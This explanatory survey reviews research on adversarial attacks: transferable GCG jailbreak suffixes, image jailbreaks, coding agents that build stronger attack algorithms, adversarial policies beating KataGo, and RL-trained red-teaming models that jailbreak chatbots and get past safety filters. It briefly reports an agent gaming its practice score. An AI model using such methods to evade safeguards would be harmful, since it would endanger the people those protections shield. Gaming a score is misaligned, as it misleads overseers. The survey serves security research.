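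On this account, transfer should fail when the target doesn't rely on the fragile patterns, which fits the 1.31% success rate against Papernot and colleagues' hardened digit reader. But transfer may not depend mainly on fragility. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that adversarial examples made on a hardened classifier transfer better than those made on a standard one, and suggests that different models share more of their sturdy features than of their fragile ones. Some failures also seem specific to one model. The 2019 paper cites work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer and found that a new classifier could learn little from them.

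A simpler explanation is that models share failures because they trained on similar data. If so, transfer should weaken as the training sets become less similar. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) used ImageNet networks to develop attacks on classifiers for other subjects. After the attacks, accuracy ranged from 18% on bird species to 89% on house numbers, which look much less like ImageNet photographs. This fits the explanation, although such classifiers also differ in their accuracy without an attack. The trackpad digits are evidence against a strict version of the explanation, because that substitute was trained without any images from the target's dataset. However, it was trained on the target's labels, so the two models were not independent.

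The third candidate is the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes on the way from input to answer. If transfer depends on these, it should fail between models that represent inputs differently, even if they were trained on the same data. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) uses a common measure of similarity between representations, centered kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how closely two networks agree on which inputs are alike. The evidence from image classifiers is mixed. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), complex networks such as DenseNet had lower similarity scores but were more vulnerable to transferred attacks, the opposite of what similarity alone would predict.

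These explanations overlap, because similar data tends to produce similar features and similar representations. Language models have made it easier to separate them.

### The 2023 claim about language models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which adds a short string of mostly meaningless text to a forbidden request. The program uses the gradient to identify promising pieces of the string to replace, tests a batch of replacements, and keeps the best. The researchers ran this search on small open models, and the strings it found also jailbroke leading closed models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Many people concluded that a single string, found cheaply on an open model, would work on almost any model.

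That conclusion was too strong. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the combinations of substitutes that had worked best in 2023 and tried the strings on 13 open models. They measured how much each string increased the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered. The share rose on some models, but the average increase was zero on Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling. Strings made on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-weight version, and strings made on the larger model failed on the smaller one. The team reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4, which OpenAI might have patched in the meantime.

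The models that resisted were mostly those trained for safety using human preferences between answers. GCG often failed on these models even with white-box access. On the larger Llama 2, strings made directly on that model raised the share of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. A string that barely works on the model it was made on can't test transfer, so the negative result is harder to interpret. Meade and colleagues say that transferable strings may exist but that GCG doesn't find them reliably.

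The choice of substitute may partly explain the 2023 successes. One of the main substitutes was Vicuna, which its developers had trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna was therefore partly an imitation of one of the targets, much like Papernot and colleagues' digit readers.

### Pictures that jailbreak one model and no other

Many chatbots also accept pictures. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) found that jailbreak pictures transfer poorly between models, even though an attacker can adjust a picture smoothly along a gradient, which should have made transfer easier. They tested more than 40 open models that take both pictures and text. With white-box access, they always found a picture that made the attacked model answer harmful requests, usually within 500 steps. These pictures had almost no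 effect on any other model, even one with the same vision component or language model. Searching on eight models together took no longer than searching on one, but the resulting picture jailbroke only those eight.

The researchers then looked for pairs of models similar enough for transfer to work. They first tested models that had started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data. A picture made to attack one of them raised the harmfulness score of the others' answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Next they attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the picture on later versions. By the third pass, the score was about 40%, close to the 30% without an attack. Transfer was strong only when they searched on eight near-copies of the target, and even then the attack failed against one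 model whose developers had trained its parts in a different order.

The result from later versions counts against the training-data explanation. The picture stopped working after further training changed how the model represented its inputs, even though the data stayed the same.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that picture attacks may fail to transfer because there are too many possible pictures. A GCG string has at most about 10^100 possible values, whereas one of their pictures has about 10^2,000,000. With so many options, a search can find a picture that works only on the models it was optimized against. This would explain why eight models were no harder to attack than one. It can't be the whole explanation, because pictures that fool ordinary classifiers have a similar number of possible values and often transfer.

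Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it enters the model. They compared two networks that give identical answers but represent inputs differently internally. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second applies an invertible transformation Q⁻¹ to the representation and adjusts its weights to keep every output the same. If an attacker changes x, both networks make the same error. If the attacker instead adds δ to the representation, the first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), which is usually different.

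If w = (1, 0) and δ = (1, 0), then δ raises the first network's output by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ = (0, 1) and the second network's output doesn't change. For a random rotation of a representation with H numbers, the effect on the second network is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)) times the effect on the first. In the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, H is 4,096, so the average effect is a little over 1% as large.

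Experiments supported the distinction. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Attacks that changed the pictures transferred between the classifiers, but attacks that changed the internal representations mostly did not. In language models, attacks that bypassed the text and fed numbers directly into the model also failed to transfer. The researchers argue that attacking a chatbot with a picture is more like attacking its internal representations, because a connecting component converts the picture into numbers and inserts them into a model built for text. When they attacked the same sort of picture-and-text models with text, success rates on models that weren't used to find the attacks ranged from 0 to 100%, and were higher for models built on the same language model.

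A picture is still an ordinary input to the vision component, and some picture attacks do transfer to chatbots. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, pictures made on other models nearly always fooled GPT-4o mini. Those attacks only had to make the vision component misread the picture, while a jailbreak also has to change how the language model responds to a harmful request. That may explain why the two studies got different results, but neither tested it directly.

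### Measuring what predicts transfer

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied text jailbreaks on 20 open models from three families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from every model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for harmful usefulness. A prompt's strength was its average score on the substitute. The prompt succeeded on the target if at least one of the target's ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

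To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for every prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of prompts on both models' lists divided by the number on either. Across all 380 combinations of substitute and target, a prompt's strength on the substitute was a better guide to success on the target when the models were more similar. No very similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similar representations seem to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

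A correlation of this kind could have another cause, such as shared training data, so the researchers changed the similarity by training substitutes to imitate a target's answers to harmless questions only. The largest increase, from 0.28 to 0.42, was between a Gemma target and a Qwen substitute. The two models had agreed on about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, and after training they agreed on about 59. Both old jailbreaks and new ones made on the retrained substitute then transferred better from the substitute to the target.

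This is the best evidence that representations matter, though it isn't conclusive. Imitation changes a model's behaviour as well as its representations, and transfer did not exactly track the similarity score. In practice, the target's owner would have seen only harmless questions while the attacker was preparing.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) examines GCG-type strings more closely. Researchers can identify a direction in a model's internal numbers that is associated with refusing. The strings that pushed the model furthest away from that direction were the most likely to transfer. For some models, transfer also depended on how strongly the original request was linked to refusal.

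Shared failures may also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether jailbreaks written for large models also work on small ones, and whether a safeguard could use this. In one example, a jailbreak made for a Llama model with 70 billion weights also drew an unsafe answer from a model with 125 million.

### When the algorithm transfers

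In all the attacks so far, the attacker transfers an input from one model to another. An attacker can also use substitutes to develop a better search algorithm, then run a new search with it on the target. *Claudini* (2026) did this with AI coding agents. The researchers gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of more than 30 published GCG-style attacks. They told it to write a better attack, test it, study the result and repeat the process without human help.

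In the practice task, the algorithm had to find a short input that made a model produce ten randomly chosen word fragments, so no harmful requests were involved. Across 100 experiments, the agent worked on three open models in turn, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. For comparison, the researchers used standard software to tune the settings of the 25 best published attacks, with 100 trials for each. The agent beat the best of these by its sixth experiment, and its 82nd version brought the loss down to about a tenth of theirs.

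The researchers then ran the new algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. It belongs to the Llama 3 family and isn't directly related to the practice models, though Meta also developed one of those. On 50 test instructions, the agent's best algorithm made the model follow the injected instruction every time, compared with 82% for the best tuned older attack. On a version with 8 billion weights, the agent's algorithm succeeded 84% of the time, and an algorithm from another agent, Kimi K2.6, reached 92%.

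In a separate experiment, the agent practised directly on its target, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that filters harmful messages. The agent developed its algorithms using one harmful request. On 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best algorithm got past the filter 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the best published attack.

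Most of the improvement came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. An agent that started with only GCG and an internet connection did far worse than one with the full library, with a final loss of 2.12 compared with 0.12. The agents also looked for shortcuts. GPT-5.5 put the required text in the starting input, which gave an excellent score on the practice task but a weaker attack on Meta-SecAlign than the tuned older methods.

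These results cast some doubt on earlier reports that a model had withstood attack, since the published algorithms were evidently far from the best available. They are weaker evidence about what an attacker with limited access could do. *Claudini* computed every attack input using the target's gradients, which requires access to its weights. Someone attacking a closed model could use the improved algorithms only on a substitute, and the resulting inputs would still need to transfer to the closed model, which the study did not test.

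## Training an opponent to beat a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found failures in KataGo by training a neural network to beat it, without using KataGo's gradients. KataGo plays Go better than any human and was then the strongest publicly available Go program. Gleave and others had already trained opponents that exploited simulated robots, but those robots performed well below human level, so a lack of skill could have explained their weaknesses.

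There was also a theoretical reason to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. It learned Go by playing against itself, and idealised versions of self-play provably approach a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like Go is a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training only approximates the ideal, but a program this strong might have come close to an equilibrium.

### How KataGo chooses a move

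Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo's network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo can choose moves directly from these probabilities, but it plays better with a tree search, which examines possible continuations one position at a time. To decide what to examine next, the program starts from the current position x and follows the move to the position c with the highest value of

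V(c) + α · p(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far from c onwards, and p(c) is the network's probability for the move. S is the number of positions examined from a given point onwards, including that point, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours likely moves that the search has barely tried.

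For example, let α be 1 and suppose the search has examined 101 positions, so the square root in the formula is 10. Move A has an average value of 0.50, a probability of 0.6 and 59 examined positions, which gives 0.50 + 6/60 = 0.60. Move B has an average value of 0.45, a probability of 0.2 and 9 examined positions, which gives 0.45 + 2/10 = 0.65. The search therefore looks at B next, although A has the higher average value so far. At the opponent's turns, the program uses a mirror image of the formula to look for the replies that are worst for it. Each pass through the tree is called a "visit", and KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

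Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and, with more than 128 visits per move, plays better than any human.

### Training against a frozen opponent

In self-play, the same network plays both sides. Wang and colleagues gave one side to a new network, the adversary, and the other to a frozen copy of KataGo, whose weights never changed. The adversary began with random weights and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network it was trying to beat. Training then repeated three steps:

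- The adversary plays games against KataGo, using a modified tree search. At its own turns in the tree it uses the formula above. At KataGo's turns it sends the position to KataGo's network and picks a reply at random according to the probabilities that come back.
- The training program collects the positions in which the adversary was to move. It leaves out KataGo's turns, because the aim is to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
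- The program adjusts the adversary's network to predict the moves its search preferred and the winner of each game.

A network with random weights loses every game against a professional-level opponent, so it has no wins to learn from. A search against a chatbot that refuses every request has the same problem. The researchers solved it with a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has published versions from throughout its training, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one. It moved on to a stronger version each time it won more than half its games. Once it reached the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

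The adversary never used KataGo's weights or gradients, but it got far more information than watching KataGo play would provide. While choosing a single move, it could query KataGo's network on hundreds of positions that never arose in the game, and each query returned a probability for every possible reply. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, a form of score access. The method also needed a target that stayed the same for about a million games and, for the curriculum, weaker versions of that target. Anyone who can run their own copy of a program has most of this, but a person playing on a Go website does not. The researchers suggested that an attacker could instead train a substitute to predict KataGo's moves from its games, but they expected this to take a very large number of games and did not try it.

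The simulation took KataGo's replies directly from its network, so it was accurate only when KataGo played without search. A more faithful version ran KataGo's full search at each simulated KataGo turn, which multiplied the computation by the number of visits in each search. The researchers used this version only in a few tests.

### Winning because KataGo passes

The first adversary trained against KataGo with its search turned off and won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training it took about 20 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100, a common AI chip of the time), or 0.13% of the computation the researchers estimate was used to train KataGo.

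The adversary takes one corner and leaves a few weak stones scattered through the rest of the board, which KataGo dominates. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer rules used, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders none of the other player's stones, so the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's territory. KataGo won only three games in a sample of 250, though in every game its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move.

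Many Go players would not count this as a loss. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting, and KataGo would then win easily. Some observers suggested that KataGo passed because its training or settings made it follow human custom. Wang and colleagues answer that they had turned off its options for human-style play, that the network receives the rules as part of its input, and that its training used these rules at least as often as any other set. So KataGo did blunder under the rules it was given. But the blunder is weak evidence of how well it judges a real fight, and it was easy to prevent. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15% of games, or 88% when the adversary used the more faithful simulation. With 32 visits, it was safe from both versions of the attack.

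The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when its remaining moves all lay inside territory that it could not lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But the patch also prevented KataGo from passing in positions where both players should pass because whoever moves first in a certain area loses stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions. It consistently beat the patched program but lost to the original.

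### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched KataGo, and its strategy changed several times during training. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search, by trapping large groups that had few empty points around them. At about 270 million steps, it switched mostly to what is now called the cyclic attack, which began to work well against KataGo with search only near 500 million steps.

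The adversary first places a small group of stones that seems doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that forms a loop. The adversary slowly encloses the loop from outside and then captures all of it. In one game the researchers describe in detail, KataGo could have saved its loop at any time until move 189, and they thought even someone who had played for a few months might have found the right move. KataGo's network typically predicts victory with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture.

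Wu suggested that networks like KataGo's misjudge groups that form a loop, which are very rare in normal games. The researchers tested this by changing one stone, which broke the loop but left the best move and the likely winner the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards completely differently.

The table shows how the fully trained adversary did against the original, unpatched KataGo.

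| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the losing move against a less-trained adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the fully trained adversary had learned to set its traps further ahead. In five positions from games that adversary won, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

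Different versions of the paper give different figures. An earlier version reports a 77.6% win rate against KataGo with 2,048 visits, by an adversary trained with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute. The 2023 conference version reports 97.3% against KataGo with 4,096 visits, by an adversary trained for longer, with 14% of the compute. These results are compatible, since the later version also reports that its adversary reached 64.6% against the patched program after using 4.7% of KataGo's compute, and 94% after 7.6%. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) later raised the estimate for KataGo's own training from at least 15,881 GPU-days to 21,681, which lowers the adversary's share from 14% to 10%. Both percentages are based on 2,223 GPU-days of training for the adversary, or about six years on a single V100.

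The adversaries were still poor Go players. *Human games*, a page of game records from the project, shows Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a Go novice, beating the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public Go server and earned a novice's ranking. It was at some disadvantage against people, because its search still simulated every opponent as KataGo. Even so, these losses rule out the possibility that the researchers had simply trained a stronger Go player.

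### What carries over to other programs

Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still planning its moves as though it were playing KataGo.

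Adversaries that beat one KataGo network did not always do well against others. Those that beat the strongest network also did well against an intermediate one but not against a very early one, and those that beat the early network did badly against both later ones. The passing adversary became more specialised as it trained, and its win rate against an older network fell to about 22%.

The attack transferred much better when a person played it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the same public server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which is a very large advantage. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more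 programs, including Tencent's closed program FineArt.

The adversary's network had learned how to respond to one particular opponent, while Pelrine understood the general idea and could adapt it. Using the attack therefore takes no more access than an ordinary game provides. But people had used and analysed KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness until a training run with score access found it.

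The weakness Wang and colleagues found in KataGo more likely comes from the way it learned to play than from a bug in its code, because a similar method also worked against a program that shares no code with it. Timbers and colleagues, whose work reached its final form in 2022, used that method on a private replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. According to Wang and colleagues, the opponent Timbers and colleagues trained won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits, the most they tested. The replica's strength is unclear, with estimates ranging from roughly the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman.

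### Three defences

Wu responded to the cyclic attack by changing KataGo's training. From December 2022, about 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with loops, many chosen by hand, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of games against a KataGo that didn't search and none of 400 against one that did. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

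Tseng and colleagues followed this contest through two later versions of KataGo and tested two defences of their own. The table lists their new adversaries and the one from May 2023. "Added cost" is the extra training each adversary needed, in GPU-days. "Total cost" also includes training the older adversary it started from, and is given as a share of the compute used to train the defended program.

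| Defended program | New adversary | Program's visits | Win rate | Added cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 1,155 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 1,697 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 1,098 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger loop | 4,096 | 75% | 293 | 9% |
| Nine-round version | Ninth-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 1,005 | 26% |
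| Nine-round version | Cyclic, stones left open to capture | 512 | 81% | 1,237 | 5% |
| Nine-round version | Cyclic, passes at the start | 512 | 91% | 211 | 9% |
| Transformer version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 409 | 467% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a loop, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a place where it would normally take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group that had seemed doomed survives. After Wu added examples of this attack and of the latest cyclic one to KataGo's training, the gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%, at the visit levels in the table. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a bigger loop and won 75% of its games. Its training took 293 GPU-days, in addition to the 3,378 already used to train the adversary it started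 from.

The nine-round version aimed to fix weaknesses before an attacker could find them. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the current adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training games, far more than in Wu's approach, and the rest were self-play. With enough search, the final program lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against, though it became slightly weaker at normal Go. It still lost most of its games to the ninth-round adversary, which it had not trained against. The researchers also trained two adversaries without access to the intermediate versions. These won easily when the program used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% of the time at 4,096, so the defence gave some protection against attackers who lack that access.

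The last defence tested whether the weakness comes from how KataGo's network processes the board. The network uses small filters, each covering only a few neighbouring points, and Wu had proposed that it learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, which fails on large loops. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. It reached the level of top human professionals and won two of three games against them. The original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games, and a retrained one won 78%. The small filters therefore cannot be the whole cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose. The attack took a lot of compute relative to the program's own training, which used only 563 GPU-days.

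Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find new attacks took about 18 times as much compute as training the defender to stop known ones (5,114 GPU-days versus 282). Tseng and colleagues see some hope in this, because a program that trained against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually have no weaknesses left that anyone had enough compute to find. So far, though, KataGo has not generalized well from the attacks it trained on. It lost to new variants of the cyclic attack after training on many old ones, whereas an amateur who knows how to handle one cyclic attack can handle nearly all of them.

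### How much Go says about other systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easiest settings for building a system that withstands attack. The programs are far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and playing well against an attacker doesn't conflict with playing well in general. They see little reason to expect simple defences to work for systems that operate in the open world if those defences fail in Go.

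Other features of Go, however, make the attacker's job easier. One player's loss is the other's gain, so any blunder that decides the game is an exploitable failure, whereas many of a chatbot's mistakes benefit nobody. Each game's result also gave the adversary an exact measure of success, and it had about a million attempts against a target that never changed. Over a game of 200 moves or more, it could steer KataGo into positions that KataGo's training had hardly covered.

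KataGo's training may also be a special case. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable. They point to methods from other games that may produce more robust players, such as training against a varied population of opponents, or the techniques behind poker programs that beat professionals. Neither team tested these methods on Go.

The Go results show that a system can beat every human and still fail in ways a novice could avoid. They cannot show how common such failures are in other kinds of AI, or what it would take to find them. The method also depended on a score that was always right, whereas the judges of a chatbot's answers can be wrong.

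## Training language models to find failures in other language models

Researchers train one language model to find failures in another, using much the same method that beat KataGo. A judge decides whether each of the second model's answers counts as a failure. Researchers call the attacking model an investigator or an automated red-teamer (red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it).

### How an investigator learns

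Training starts with an ordinary language model and a list of goals, such as a forbidden request that the target should answer or a false statement that it should make. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a typical loop:

- The investigator writes several inputs for each goal.
- The target responds to each input.
- A judge scores the responses. The judge can be another language model, a fixed rule or a classifier.
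- The training program removes duplicates and adjusts the investigator's weights. Inputs that scored above the average for their goal become more likely, and inputs that scored below it become less likely.

Suppose the investigator writes four inputs for one goal, and only one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. The successful input is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it, so training makes the investigator more likely to write inputs like the successful one.

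The program computes gradients only for the investigator, so it doesn't need the target's weights. Decision-only access can be enough, although scores help. Training also spreads the computation for the search over many goals. A trained investigator can write an input for a new goal straight away, whereas a GCG attack runs a long search for each string.

### Getting a first success

If all the inputs for a goal fail, they all score exactly the average and the investigator learns nothing. The same happens if they all succeed. When each input succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K inputs contains both successes and failures is

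1 − s^K − (1 − s)^K

With eight inputs per group, 57% of groups are useful for training when the success rate is 10%, but only 0.8% are when it is 0.1%. *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which concerns prompt injection, calls this the cold-start problem. It reports that existing methods cannot train an effective attacker against a robust frontier model because an untrained attacker almost never succeeds. It addresses the problem with a curriculum, which is also how the KataGo adversary got its first wins.

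In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small open model, Slingshot, to talk a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, into misusing its tools, for example to reveal private data. Slingshot saw only Qwen's replies and shortened reports of what Qwen's tools returned. Half the training used a target with extra instructions to be vigilant about security, and half used an easier version without them. An attacker trained only on easy targets may learn tricks that fail on harder ones, while one trained only on hard targets may make no progress. A judge also gave partial credit for a coherent strategy, even when the attack failed.

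On the hardest tasks, which it had not seen in training, Slingshot succeeded 67.0% of the time, compared with a baseline of 1.7%. Without the partial credit, it reached 58.5%. Training took 156 hours of computing on an A100, a common AI chip, and used no human examples of successful attacks.

### Measuring the design choices

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) varied the parts of such a system one at a time. The attacker was simpler than an investigator. A small neural network chose among five kinds of edit, such as shortening or rephrasing, and a separate language model made the chosen edit to the attack. The four targets were small open models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

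The main comparison was between two rewards, both based on how similar the target's answer was to a reference answer written by a model with little safety training. The graded reward was the similarity itself, from 0 to 1. The all-or-nothing reward was 1 if the similarity exceeded 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The table shows the success rate, which is the share of answers that reached the 0.7 threshold and contained no typical words of refusal.

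| Target | No attack | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

The graded reward worked slightly better on the Llama models, and the all-or-nothing reward worked clearly better on the other two. With separate filters checking the inputs and outputs, the graded reward worked better in every combination. The researchers suggest that partial credit helps when successes are rare but can mislead the attacker when they are common, because an answer can resemble the reference without being a real success. The results with filters fit this explanation, but those without filters fit it less well, since Qwen complied with fewer unaltered requests than the larger Llama model, although the margins of error overlap.

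Other changes had mixed effects:

- Allowing up to 50 edits per attempt instead of 5 helped on the Llama models, hurt on Qwen and made little difference on Tiny Aya.
- Doubling the number of available edits made the attacker worse on all the targets, probably because it had more options to explore with the same amount of training.
- Training on 20 harmful requests worked better than training on 5 or on 520.
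- A bonus for passing a similarity threshold did not help, and two different reinforcement-learning algorithms performed about equally well.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that graded rewards and longer attempts contribute most to success, but their results support this only for some targets. The measure of success is also weak. It counted nearly 39% of Tiny Aya's answers to unaltered requests as successes, and the researchers acknowledge that some reference answers may be refusals, which would inflate the rates.

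### Keeping the proposals varied

Once an investigator finds an input that works, training favours similar inputs. Slingshot, for instance, could hold long conversations but settled on short messages phrased like instructions. This narrowing, called mode collapse, is a serious problem for a developer who wants to find as many failures as possible, though not for an attacker who needs only one.

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained an investigator model to read a description of a behaviour and write a single prompt intended to produce it in a target model. So that the investigator would not have to start from scratch, they first collected ordinary prompts, recorded the target's answers, and trained the investigator to work backwards from each answer to its prompt. The investigator then wrote pairs of prompts for each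 wanted behaviour, and they trained it to favour the prompt that made the wanted answer more likely. This step required score access because it used the probabilities that the target assigned to its words.

At this point some investigators mostly asked the target to repeat the wanted text, which works but reveals little. The researchers therefore trained a series of investigators and penalised each one for repeating what the earlier ones did. The reward for a prompt x and a wanted answer y was

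log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the target gives answer y to prompt x, q(x | y) is the probability that the earlier investigators would have written that prompt for that answer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λ is 0.5, a prompt that works with probability 0.9 and that earlier investigators would have written with probability 0.5 scores about 0.24. A prompt that works with probability 0.3 but that they would have written with probability 0.001 scores about 2.25. Training therefore favors the second, newer prompt, even though it works less often.

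On a subset of AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests, the investigators succeeded on every request against Llama 3.1 8B and on 98% against Llama 3.3 70B. They were also tested on causing hallucinations, where a model states something false as fact. They tried to get the model to give a particular wrong answer, such as that veins look blue because the blood in them lacks oxygen. Li and colleagues report a success rate of 85% on these tests, and above 80% on eliciting strange behaviours based on descriptions in a psychology manual.

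Not all of these are exploitable failures. A false statement about veins benefits nobody, and people might never write a prompt that causes it unless they are trying to. But the results show that the same training method can search for almost any behaviour that a judge can recognise.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can count a harmless answer as a success or miss a real failure. Such mistakes have fairly little effect on an attacker that only follows instructions. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) kept two attackers fixed and varied the judge model. Better judges selected better attacks, but the chance that at least one of 25 attempts worked hardly changed. Judging mistakes affect a trained investigator more, because training will favour inputs that elicit whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

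Nellessen and Kachman avoided this problem for their main reward by checking the target's actions. An attack succeeded only if the target ran the forbidden tool with the right details or revealed the protected information. No such check exists for many of the failures people worry about most. For example, a program cannot easily confirm that instructions for making a dangerous chemical would work.

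An investigator can also cheat by changing something a real attacker could not control. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an investigator that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. A mix of programmed rules and language models checked every attack, and invalid ones received no reward.

### Attacks on leading models

In September 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported that on 48 high-risk tasks, small open-weight investigators succeeded 78% of the time against GPT-5-main, 92% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 90% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success meant getting the target to provide forbidden help. It doesn't establish that anyone could have used that help to cause harm. The targets' weights are not public, so the attacks could not use the targets' gradients. Newer models have since replaced all three targets, so the figures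 don't describe current systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other language models. Training it took about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs, and OpenAI calls this the largest documented training run devoted to the safety of language models. GPT-Red trained against a varied group of models, so that it would not rely on the quirks of one model, and the group was learning to resist it at the same time. OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for successful attacks and the other models for resisting them while still completing their original tasks.

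GPT-Red can test an attack on the target, read the result and revise the attack before submitting a final version. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising attacks this way succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts. Wallace and colleagues also compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest that differed from those in its training. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, roughly matched the human contestants when prompted to write a single attack and did better when it could query the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the contestants or GPT-5.5 in either setup. GPT-Red also found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

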